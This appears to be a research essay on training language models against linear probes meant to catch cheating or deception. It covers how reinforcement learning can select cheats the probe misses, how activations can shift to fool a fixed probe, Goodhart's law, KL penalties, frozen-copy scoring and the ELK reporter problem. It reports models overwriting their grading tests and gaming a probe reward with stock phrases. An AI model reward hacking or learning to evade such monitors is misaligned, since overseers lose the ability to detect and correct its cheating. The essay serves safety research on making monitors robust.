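Suppose a missed cheat earns a reward of 2, an unflagged honest program earns 1, and any flagged program earns −1. Each step of size η multiplies the odds of a missed cheat against an unflagged honest program by e^(2η)/e^η = e^η. If the odds start at 1 to 19, they reach 1 to 1 when the step sizes add up to ln 19, or about 2.9.

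| Summed step size | Honest programs | Cheats the probe catches | Cheats the probe misses | All flagged programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 1 | 78.3% | 10.5% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 71.1% | 1.3% | 27.6% | 1.4% |
| 2.94 | 49.9% | 0.1% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 11.3% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |

The argument fits the early steps well. At the start, the share of unflagged honest programs grows about nine times as fast as the share of missed cheats. Cheating falls from 50% of programs to a low of about 21% at a summed step size of 1.2, then rises again. By a summed step size of 2.94, the model cheats as often as it did before training.

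The share of flagged programs falls the whole time, so a developer who watches only the flags sees what looks like steady improvement. But the probe caught 95% of cheats at first and now catches 0.3%, even though its weights and the way the model represents any given program have not changed. Selection among the model's own programs was enough to produce a readout shift.

A better probe delays this, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the odds. If the probe missed one cheat for every 10,000 honest programs it left unflagged, parity would come at ln 10,000, or about 9.2, roughly three times as far. In a short run, though, the model might hardly ever produce a cheat that the probe misses. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models for 200 steps, with 256 answers at each step. At a starting rate of one in 10,000, those 51,200 answers would include about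 five missed cheats.

### When missed cheats do not take over

Missed cheats displace honest work in the example because they earn more. If a missed cheat and an honest program both earned 1, the odds would stay at 1 to 19 however long training went on. A developer can therefore greatly reduce the problem by repairing the task reward, such as by adding tests that a hard-coded answer fails. The danger is greatest where honest attempts mostly fail, because honest work then earns little on average and missed cheats displace it faster.

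The example also assumes that missed cheats have something in common that the model can learn to produce. If the probe instead missed 5% of cheats purely by chance, a cheat would earn 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.85 on average, and an honest program would earn 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90. The odds of cheating would shrink by a factor of e^(1.75η) per step, and would be about 1 to 170 once the step sizes summed to 2.94.

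Rad and colleagues analyse this benign case for GRPO. Let p be the probability of a bad answer, and let J be the share of good answers that the checker accepts minus the share of bad answers that it accepts. With random errors,

dp/dt = −η·(J/σ)·p²(1 − p)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, p falls towards zero, and a noisier checker only makes it fall more slowly. The probe in the example has J = 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, comfortably on the right side. The researchers tested the prediction by corrupting the rewards of Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, as it learned to write Python. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

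Unlike artificial noise, which has no pattern for a model to find, a probe is a fixed function of the activations, so there is always a reason why it misses one cheat and catches another. Cundy and Gleave's detector relied partly on syntax, which a model can easily learn to vary. The formula is therefore a good guide only when the misses have such varied causes that reinforcing one missed cheat doesn't help the model get the next one past the detector.

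Training can also reinforce a cheat that the probe misses only if the model samples it. Likewise, in the formula, p stays at 1 if it starts there, because training cannot reinforce good answers that the model never samples. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a small example. Qwen2.5-0.5B learned arithmetic from a checker that, because of a planted bug, also accepted one particular wrong number. The model never produced that number by itself. When the prompt included the number as a hint, with an example of copying it and with harder sums, the model cheated on every problem within about five training steps.

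The experimenter then changed the checker to require at least four lines of working, correct or not. The easiest way to cheat was now to invent plausible steps and finish with the hinted number, which is much harder to spot. The model hardly ever did this. Its cheating rate reached 6% once and then returned to zero, while its true accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. The result shows that honest work can displace disguised cheating, but it comes from single runs of one tiny model, so it gives little idea of how often this will happen. A more capable model might well have sampled the disguised cheat.

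Supporters of the selection argument concede that it probably fails against a superintelligence that reasons about how to get past the probe. Such a system would deliberately cheat in ways the probe misses, so the starting odds of 1 to 19 would no longer apply.

Rewarding honest answers can also reinforce bad reasons for giving them. A comment on *RL generalization is controlled by why the policy took an action* points out that when a model reaches a right answer through some line of reasoning, the gradient favours using that reasoning more often. For example, a model might note in its written reasoning that "the checker would notice a shortcut here" and then write an honest program. Rewarding the program also strengthens that reasoning, which could lead the model to take the shortcut on a task without a checker.

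### Can reward still move the activations?

Critics object that the same weights compute both the policy and the activations, so an update that makes some answer more likely also changes the activations on every other text. They add that reinforcement learning regularly finds good solutions without a gradient through the reward, and that it might reach the same deceptive solutions given enough steps. On this view, the reassuring experiments were too short.

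The point about shared weights is correct. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* compared Qwen2.5-0.5B before and after ordinary reinforcement learning on arithmetic, with no probe in the reward. Training changed the weights by only 0.03%, but when the two models were given the same text, their activations differed more with depth, reaching a relative difference of 0.25 at the last layer. Random weight changes of the same size changed the activations in deep layers about a hundred times less.

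These figures don't show which way the activations move relative to a probe, which is the subject of the usual reply to the critics. Suppose we rotate the residual stream by multiplying every matrix that writes to it by a rotation and every matrix that reads from it by the reverse rotation. The model still writes every text with the same probability, but a fixed probe now reads quite different activations. A gradient through the probe could push the model towards a rotation that lowers the score. The policy gradient has no term that pushes it that way, because the rotation doesn't change the probability of any answer.

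Ordinary reinforcement learning is also an imperfect comparison, because standard proofs that policy gradients converge assume that the same answer always earns the same reward. When the probe reads the model in training, the reward for an answer changes as the weights change, and the policy gradient omits the term that would exploit this. So those proofs give no reason to expect training to find the activations that best fool the probe.

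Activations can still drift by accident, and the reward can then reinforce the drift. If ordinary updates happen to move some kind of cheat to the safe side of the probe's boundary, that cheat earns the full reward and becomes more common. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* reports that Taufeeque and colleagues found that adding a probe penalty caused no more drift than ordinary reinforcement learning, but cautions that this might not hold on tasks where honest solutions are much harder to find. The critics' complaint about short runs is therefore still reasonable, but their claim that reward and gradient eventually produce the same result does not follow.

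*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda's 2026 defence of such research, lists putting a probe score in the loss and putting one in the reward as separate methods. In the comments, Nanda called the reward less concerning, though he said it might still break the probe. A commenter guessed that the reward would be worse, because backpropagating through a probe would most likely make only that probe fail, whereas a model that learned from reward to keep its thinking from triggering a probe would probably evade other probes too. Nanda replied by comparing probes to reward models, and said that training against reward models does not seem to have ruined interpretability.

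The commenter's guess has a plausible mechanism. The shortest shift along −w is specific to one probe, and new probes still worked after the Zurich and Tübingen researchers trained against a frozen one. A change of wording alters the input to every probe at every layer, so several probes could fail together if the model learns to surround its cheats with honest-sounding text. But the change of wording also leaves evidence that a person or another model can read, unlike a shift in activations. Nanda's comparison is only partly reassuring, because reward models normally do not read the activations of the model being trained.

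### Updating desires but not beliefs

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, suggests not using the reward to train whatever the detector reads. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* starts with human compassion. People can feel bad because they believe a distant friend is suffering, even though they can't see or hear it. The brain's reward must therefore respond to something inside a learned model of the world, so learning from that reward is a kind of training against an internal detector.

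Byrnes accepts the standard warning about training against an internal detector and asks why the brain does not learn to defeat its own. He answers that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them in different ways. In his simplified picture, a thought or plan is a pattern b in the belief system, and the desire system gives it a value v·b, much as a linear probe would. Reward adjusts the weights v, while prediction errors adjust the beliefs. The detector reads b and contributes to the reward, but the reward does not directly change b, so no gradient makes the detector's reading less accurate.

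On 13 February 2026, Byrnes added a correction. Suppose the belief system already contains two deceptive plans, one that triggers the detector and one that does not. Learning from prediction errors won't create the undetected plan or push towards it. But if the system happens to try it, the reward goes up and the system will try it more often. A plan that goes only part of the way might also earn slightly more reward than the alternatives, and the system could then improve on it step by step. Missed cheats took over in the table through the same selection. Byrnes still considers the design much less obviously doomed than training a language model against a probe, because the reward cannot directly rewrite the structure of the belief system, but he leaves open whether it would work at all.

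Language models have no such division, which Byrnes calls a huge difference between them and brains. One suggestion is to create the division with gradient routing, which applies chosen updates only to chosen weights. The detector's reward would then change the weights responsible for desires but not those responsible for beliefs. Nobody knows whether a language model's weights divide up this way, or whether training could make them do so without making the model worse.

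### Scoring the text with a frozen copy

A simpler way to protect the readout is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, so that only a change in the text can change the score. The score s_θ(y) in the formula then no longer depends on θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is zero and the policy gradient is the full gradient of the expected reward. Accidental drift in the trained model's activations no longer affects the reward for a given text either.

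In their work on hallucinations, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma this way for 360 steps. They multiplied the probe's score by two scores from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic, to discourage strange text that the probes might score highly. They estimate that probe rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800. Checking the claims with Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search would have cost about $344,000.

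The model's own hallucinations fell by 10 points even though it made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original model (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the drop did not come from saying less. Another 35 of the 58 points came from the effect of corrections on the text that followed. Prasad and colleagues report that the untrained model got 24.9 points from this effect when the same probes were used to pick where it should correct itself. Much of the 58 points therefore comes from interrupting the model at the right moment, which requires no training against a probe.

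The probes also still worked after training. The researchers used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempted corrections, once with the probes on the frozen copy and once with them on the trained model. The success rates were essentially the same, though this check used a single training run. The probes that detect false claims, which were not used in the reward, caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations at a fixed threshold, and 85% of the claims they flagged were false.

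The experiment can't really support the conclusion in the company's summary that "changing behaviour turns out to be far easier than changing representations". The reward probes read a frozen copy, so changing the trained model's representations would not in itself have raised its reward, however easy the change might have been. The model could still have learned to write corrections that the probes scored as right but that were wrong. Success rates judged by Gemini rose during training, which is decent evidence that the model mostly did not do this. However, Gemini also supplied the labels for fitting the probes, so any mistakes it made would affect both the probes and the measured success rates.

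Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* agrees that simply backpropagating through a probe teaches the model to fool it, and reports that the frozen-copy method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. But Prasad and colleagues caution that further optimisation might change the result. To find out how much the frozen copy contributed, someone would have to repeat the training with the reward probes on the live model and everything else the same.

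Running the probe on a frozen copy loses any information in the trained model's activations that is not expressed in the text, which matters more for deception than for hallucination. The copy did not write the text, so it can only represent what the original model would make of it. For false claims the loss may be small, because both models learned roughly the same facts. But suppose the trained model has learned to leave a subtle flaw in a program that the original model would see as an honest mistake. A deception probe on the frozen copy would miss the deception, while the same probe on the trained model might catch it. Freezing the copy keeps training from changing how the probed model represents a given text, but it gives up the private information that made an internal detector attractive.

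### Lowering the advantage of suspicious answers

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, keeps the detector on the model being trained and changes how the detector's score enters the reward. They gave two small models a way to overwrite the tests that graded their code, and used a direction for shortcut-taking to make overwriting them less rewarding.

They found the direction without any examples of cheating at code. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on other subjects. The sentences in each pair are alike except that one endorses an illegitimate shortcut. The direction d is the average difference in activations over 60 of the pairs, and they kept the other 20 for testing. This makes d a difference between class means, and Sadeghi and Becker found that directions of this kind are closer to the ones that best change behaviour.

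During training, each answer gets a score h·d from layers 60 to 75% of the way up the model. Subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation gives a standardised score z. If z is positive, the more successful version of the method changes the reward r to

r′ = r·(1 − α·σ(z)),

where σ is the sigmoid function and α sets the strength. If z is zero or negative, the reward stays as it was. GRPO then computes advantages from the new rewards. The order matters, because otherwise the normalisation would not take the penalties into account.

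Wu and Tang say the score comes from the last token of the prompt. If that were literally true, every answer to a prompt would get the same score, z would always be zero, and the penalty would never apply. The score presumably comes from a token in the answer, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one.

| Share of problems on which the model overwrote the tests | Phi-4-mini | Llama-3.2-3B |
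|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 53.4% |
| Penalty from a language model that reads the answer | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 15.1% |

Advantage Modification also restored much of Phi-4-mini's ability to solve problems without cheating. When the models couldn't edit the tests, the one trained with no intervention solved 1.2% of the problems, the one trained with Advantage Modification solved 12.0%, and one that never had the chance to cheat solved 15.2%. The judge that reads only the text stopped the cheating nearly as well, so most of the benefit in this setting doesn't depend on access to activations.

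The effect of α fits the selection argument closely. A successful cheat received a reward of 3.5, and an honest program that ran but failed the tests received 0.5. For a successful cheat with z = 1, σ(z) is 0.73. Its reward falls to 0.94 with α = 1, which is still more than the failed honest program gets, and to −1.62 with α = 2. In Phi-4-mini, cheating fell from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2, and stronger penalties made little further difference. If the verdict lowers the reward for cheating too little, cheating can remain the best option available, especially on problems that the model can rarely solve honestly.

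Because the scores are standardised, shifting the activations of every answer by the same amount along −d also shifts the group's average, and z doesn't change. The uniform shift that defeats a frozen probe in the loss therefore doesn't lower the penalty here. But standardising also makes the penalty relative, so in a group where every answer cheats, those that score below average keep their full reward.

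Wu and Tang also recomputed their directions after reinforcement learning and found them almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 to those of the original model. This suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning barely changes the directions, even when the model learns to cheat. But they compared only models trained without the penalty, so the result does not show that the directions stay the same when the reward depends on them.

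### Using the verdict only to choose the data

A developer can also use the detector before training starts, to decide which examples the model will learn from. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes doing this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers had taught the model to comply with some harmful requests that it used to refuse. The researchers used a probe to find the examples responsible, and when they removed those examples and trained again, the behaviour became much less common.

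Here the detector's score is not part of the training objective, and the model can't try new answers against the detector, so the contents of the data limit how much damage the detector's mistakes can do. If a developer filters the 32 programs from the earlier example, 16 remain, of which 0.8 on average are cheats. A model that learned to imitate them perfectly would cheat 5% of the time, and no step in the process would reward it for cheating more.

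The protection weakens if the developer repeats the process on the model's own new programs. If the probe missed cheats at random, a second round of filtering would cut cheating from 5% to about 0.3%. But if the probe always misses one kind of cheat, the remaining 5% is all of that kind, and filtering again with the same probe removes none of it. If the developer also keeps only the programs that pass the tests, and the missed cheats pass more often than honest attempts, the repeated filtering becomes a slow form of reinforcement learning that increases the cheats' share every round.

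It also matters which responses the labels reward. In Cundy and Gleave's simulation, the preferences ranked an undetected lie above the truth. A developer avoids teaching the model that preference by using the detector only to discard flagged examples and ranking the rest with a source that does not favour lies.

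## What does Goodhart's law predict for a detector under pressure?

A developer who uses a probe's verdict in training, whether as a gradient, a reward or a label, is treating the probe's score as a proxy for whether the model cheats, which is harder to measure. Goodhart's law is the standard warning about such proxies. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

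In that form the law is too general to help much with a particular probe. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. These often occur together but have quite different consequences for a detector.

### Four ways for a probe to fail

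In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus random error. Choosing the cases with the best proxy value then also chooses cases with lucky errors. Among the programs to which a noisy probe gives its lowest scores, some are honest and others just happened to score low. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the shortfall. If the goal and the error are independent and both follow bell curves, the expected gain in the goal is the gain in the proxy multiplied by

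Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(error)).

If the error has a third of the variance of the goal, programs that score 4 units better than average are really 3 units better. More selection always helps, though by less than the score suggests, so regressional error alone cannot make a model worse.

In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, optimisation pushes the system out of the range in which anyone observed the connection between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A probe faces the same problem once training changes the model's programs and activations. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act on, compares the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It adds that extremal failures are harder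 to anticipate because they involve a sharp change as the system scales up.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives a condition that would rule out large losses. If the proxy is within ε of the goal for every policy that training could choose, the policy with the best proxy value is at most 2ε worse than the best policy available, because the proxy can overrate the chosen policy by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. A probe with an AUROC of 0.98 doesn't meet this condition, because its errors are rare among existing texts, but training searches for policies that write different texts.

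In the causal form, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. A gradient that moves every activation along −w changes a probe's score in almost exactly the same way. In a subtler case, the proxy and the goal share a cause. If careful programmers write both honest code and neat comments, a probe may learn to detect the neat comments, and rewarding those won't make the code honest.

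In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, an agent with its own goals exploits the measure. A model might work out that a probe reads its activations and deliberately choose cheats that the probe misses. The other forms need no such intention, because training itself can select for such cheats. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Their models were of the GPT-3 generation, so it would be unwise to assume that current models are also too weak.

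### A good predictor that made a bad reward

*Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a student project from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, illustrates the causal form of Goodhart's law. The students trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers, using each exactly once, to reach a target. A short program can check any answer, so the students always knew whether an answer was correct, which is what the probe was meant to predict.

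After the model was trained with the checker as the reward, a linear probe fitted to the activations at the end of its written reasoning predicted whether the answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

Next they trained the model for 100 steps with the probe's score as the only reward. When they started from the model already trained on the checker, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the average checker score fell from 0.57 to 0.32. When they started from the model before any reinforcement learning, the probe score again reached 0.99, and the share of correct first answers on a separate test fell from 29.0% to 7.3%. Training on the checker from the same starting point had raised that share to 55.0%.

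The models had learned to write in a style that the probe scored highly. The students counted seven kinds of stock phrase, such as "let me", "step by step" and "verified". In the checker-trained model, 15% of answers contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. In the model trained on the probe reward from the start, every answer contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. When asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, that model answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

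The probe was fitted to answers in which correct arithmetic and orderly presentation tended to occur together. Another warning sign, before the model was trained against the probe, was that adding the probe's direction to the activations changed accuracy no more than adding a random direction did. The direction therefore correlated with correctness but did not cause it. When the test was repeated after training, accuracy was 8 points higher with the probe's direction than with a random one at one strength, but 5 points lower at double that strength. The students take the 8-point difference as a sign that training had partly made the direction causal, but it seems weak evidence for that conclusion.

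The experiment used one small model on one task, with one run from each starting point. The collapse did not occur when the students multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, which limits the reward for a wrong answer to 0.1 however highly the probe scores it. Accuracy was then 61.1%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone, but the difference was not significant in their stricter analysis. The fix is sensible but needs a reliable checker, and developers want a deception probe mainly for cases where they don't have one.

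### How much optimisation is too much?

In the run that started from the checker-trained model, the checker's score rose slightly, from 0.572 to 0.582 at step 20, before it fell. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall much more carefully in 2022, using reward models instead of probes.

Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human raters. Smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model π0 to the optimised model π:

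KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log(π(y)/π0(y))].

This is zero if the two models write every text with the same probability, and grows as they diverge. Its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score followed one curve when they took the best of n answers and another when they used reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data. (This β is not the coefficient of a KL penalty, which is also usually written β.) The gain peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. It falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

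The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using results with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They attribute most of β to extremal failure and link α to regressional error. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. These findings don't help a developer who sees only the proxy score, because that score keeps rising after the gold score has peaked.

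The formula also gives a reason to refit a detector during training. Suppose a developer covers a distance d in k equal stages, with a fresh proxy for each, and α and β stay the same throughout. Each stage adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Refitting therefore adds β·d·log k, which offsets extremal failure but leaves the loss from regressional error unchanged. This fits the finding that an updated probe reduced harmful answers much more than a frozen one, although Gao and colleagues did not test the formula on repeated rounds.

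Later work supports the general shape better than the exact equations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the logarithmic curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, but the best-of-n form, a quadratic in d, fits those results about as well.

The main revision concerns how the limit depends on data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that if a proxy has learned from M comparisons and the KL divergence may not exceed K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

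√min(log M, K).

Once K passes about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimisation gains nothing and may make things worse. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, √log M accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in the best gain, although plain log M did nearly as well. Under the √log M formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the best gain by only about 40%. If probes behave similarly, more labelled examples will do little to let a developer train harder against one. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, so they did not retest the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning.

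A probe may also not follow these curves at all. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's other run, which started from a model that had not yet had any reinforcement learning, the checker's score had already fallen from 0.298 to 0.190 by step 20, with no sign of an initial gain. This is probably because they had fitted the probe on a different model's answers. A developer can't count on a safe early period if the probe is a poor match for the model from the start.

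### Do rare, enormous errors matter?

Developers often limit the KL divergence from the original model, hoping that the reward stays accurate for models close to it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Some models then have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but are no more useful than the original model.

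For example, suppose the original model writes an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. Now change the model so that it writes such answers with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward rises by about 10 or more. With t = 10,000, the change affects one answer in a thousand and the KL divergence is about 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats. Higher values of t give the same gain with even less divergence.

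*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also finds that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, even without a KL limit. Normally distributed errors produce only a weak Goodhart effect, but if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring cases.

This construction needs enormous rewards, so it cannot work on a probe score between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. To see why, imagine that each answer's score is the probability that a coin lands heads. Replacing answers by coin flips can only discard information, so it cannot increase the KL divergence. Moving the average score from q to p must therefore cost at least as much as moving the coin:

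KL ≥ p·log(p/q) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Lowering a deception probe's average score from 0.5 to 0.05 requires a KL divergence of at least 0.49 nats, even if the model finds a rare trick. This bound is also a reason to treat Yeung and Ramaswamy's KL figures with caution. They report 0.37 for the run in which the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, but if the score depended only on the text, that rise would need at least 0.74. Their probe read a copy of the model that they refreshed during training, so the activations behind the score may have changed too. Alternatively, their figure may measure something other than the divergence between whole answers.

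The protection disappears if the developer rewards the logit w·h + b instead of the score, because the logit has no fixed limits. That may not matter much in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that rewards from two open reward models mostly looked normally distributed, though they did not examine probes.

A bounded score also limits the deterrent. If the penalty is λ times the score, it can't exceed λ, so a cheat that gains more than λ on the task still increases the total reward, even when the probe is certain. Kwa and colleagues make a related point about a stock-trading agent. If its developer squeezes profits and losses into a fixed range, the agent has no extra incentive to avoid the very largest losses.

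Errors without heavy tails can also do damage if they depend on the true value. Suppose the true value of an answer follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact except for true values between −1 and 1, where it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every true value, yet the answers with the highest proxy values are nearly all mediocre ones with large positive noise, and their average true value tends to zero. A probe could easily have this weakness if it is reliable on honest programs and blatant cheats but not on subtle ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw a decline even though open reward models seem to have light tails.

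### What a KL penalty allows

Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, which gives the objective

E_π[R(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where β now sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model for this objective has a simple form. Define

π*(y) = π0(y)·e^(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing R(y) as β·log e^(R(y)/β) and combining the logarithms turns the objective into

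β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

The term β·log Z is the same for every π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. So the objective is highest when π = π*. The optimal model multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Take the earlier example, in which missed cheats start at odds of 1 to 19 against unflagged honest programs. A missed cheat earns 2, an unflagged honest program 1 and any flagged program −1. At the optimum, the odds of a missed cheat are

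(1/19)·e^((2 − 1)/β) = e^(1/β)/19.

| β | Missed cheats per unflagged honest program | Programs that cheat | Programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.05 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 31% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 22% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 29% | 1.4% |
| 0.34 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1,160 | 99.9% | 0.0% |

The balance point is β = 1/ln 19, or about 0.34. With a weaker penalty, most programs that get past the probe are cheats.

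The natural policy gradient passed through these same distributions without any penalty. A KL coefficient of β gives the distribution that unpenalised training reaches when its step sizes add up to 1/β. So in this example, the KL penalty has the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues saw much the same in their experiments, where the gold score depended on how far the model had moved and not on whether a penalty had limited that movement.

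So no choice of β removes the cheating here. Cheating is lowest, at about 21%, when β = 0.83, and the falling share of flagged programs again doesn't reveal this minimum. Only the ratio R/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β that works in one project may not suit another. Cundy and Gleave's experiments confirm that the coefficient also matters for real models.

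The penalty is more useful against cheats that are initially very rare. At β = 0.34, the odds of a missed cheat rise by a factor of 19. If the model started with one missed cheat for every 10,000 unflagged honest programs, it would end with 19. A bounded reward and a strong KL penalty together limit how much more common any rare answer can become, a kind of guarantee that is lost when rewards are heavy-tailed.

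But the KL divergence compares only the probabilities of texts, so rotating the residual stream, as in the earlier example, leaves it at zero. If the developer trains through the probe, the probe's score can in principle fall to zero at d = 0, and neither the penalty nor the curves of Gao and colleagues would reflect the drop.

### What the law leaves open

Goodhart's law gives good reason to expect that once a developer trains a model on a probe's score, the score will overstate the improvement, but much weaker reason to expect a readout shift. If the error is purely regressional, the model does cheat less, though the score exaggerates how much less. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, optimising an imperfect proxy produced real gains before it produced losses.

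Even a severe failure can be a change in the model's behaviour rather than a readout shift. The Countdown models' scores changed, but the models also got much worse at arithmetic, which nobody wanted. Similarly, training against a deception probe could produce a new fault, and a developer looking only for the old deception wouldn't find it.

Goodhart's law is equally vague about when things go wrong. Two Countdown runs used the same probe and training method, but one went wrong after about 30 steps and the other almost immediately. To predict such differences, a developer would need to know which ways of raising the reward the model can use and which of them training finds first.

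## Which change is easier for the network to learn?

A change in behaviour and a readout shift can lower a probe's score equally. Even when several changes lower the loss by the same amount, training tends to find some of them and not others. Researchers call this inductive bias.

### Why training favours small changes

Gradient descent moves the weights fastest in the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of movement. If a readout shift lowers the probe's logit by 2 for each unit the weights move, and a change in behaviour lowers it by 1, the weights move twice as fast towards the readout shift. Each unit of that movement also lowers the logit twice as much, so the readout shift produces four-fifths of the total fall. The trained model ends up with both changes, but mostly the one that needs less movement for the same fall in the logit.

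Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on new data, also starts from a network that already has many features. Reusing one of them usually takes smaller weight changes than building a new one. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying abilities and typically added a minimal transformation on top, which they called a wrapper. An ability that seemed to be lost came back after a few steps of further training on a task where it was useful.

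Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found something similar in GPT2-medium, a small, older model. They reduced its toxic language with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The trained model kept its toxic capabilities but bypassed them, and a simple intervention made it toxic again. A later paper, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), examines four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and concludes that a popular explanation, that DPO dampens a few "toxic neurons", is incomplete.

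Neither experiment trained against a detector, and both used models or tasks far simpler than current ones. But they do suggest that a small change inside a model can really change its behaviour, since GPT2-medium did write less toxic text. So if a developer's penalty stops a model from cheating, the ability to cheat probably remains, and a few more training steps might be enough to bring the cheating back.

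### The translator and the human simulator

An older dispute about AI honesty also depends on which solution is easier to learn. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider an AI that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. In their best-known example, the AI guards a diamond. Some actions tamper with the cameras so that the diamond looks safe after a thief has taken it. The AI's internal state may contain the fact that the diamond is gone, and the developer wants to extract that fact.

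To do so, the developer trains a second network, the reporter, which reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is safe. People provide the training answers, for situations simple enough for them to judge. Training could produce a reporter that translates the AI's knowledge into human terms, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls direct translation. It could also produce a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the right answer on every training example. Their answers differ only in the cases that matter, when the cameras mislead people.

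These two reporters fit the training data equally well, so researchers proposed adding terms to the loss that favor translation. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers are hard to predict or depend sensitively on the AI's internal state, because a human simulator was expected to ignore most of that state. But a simulator can use the state as a random seed to pick one of the situations compatible with the camera images. Its answers then vary with the state without revealing anything about it. If simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, simulating a person with a random seed is too.

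Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) trains a detector on a fixed AI. Training against a probe instead trains the AI, with the detector held fixed at least for a while. In both cases a good solution and a bad one can fit the training signal equally well, so the result depends on which is easier to learn.

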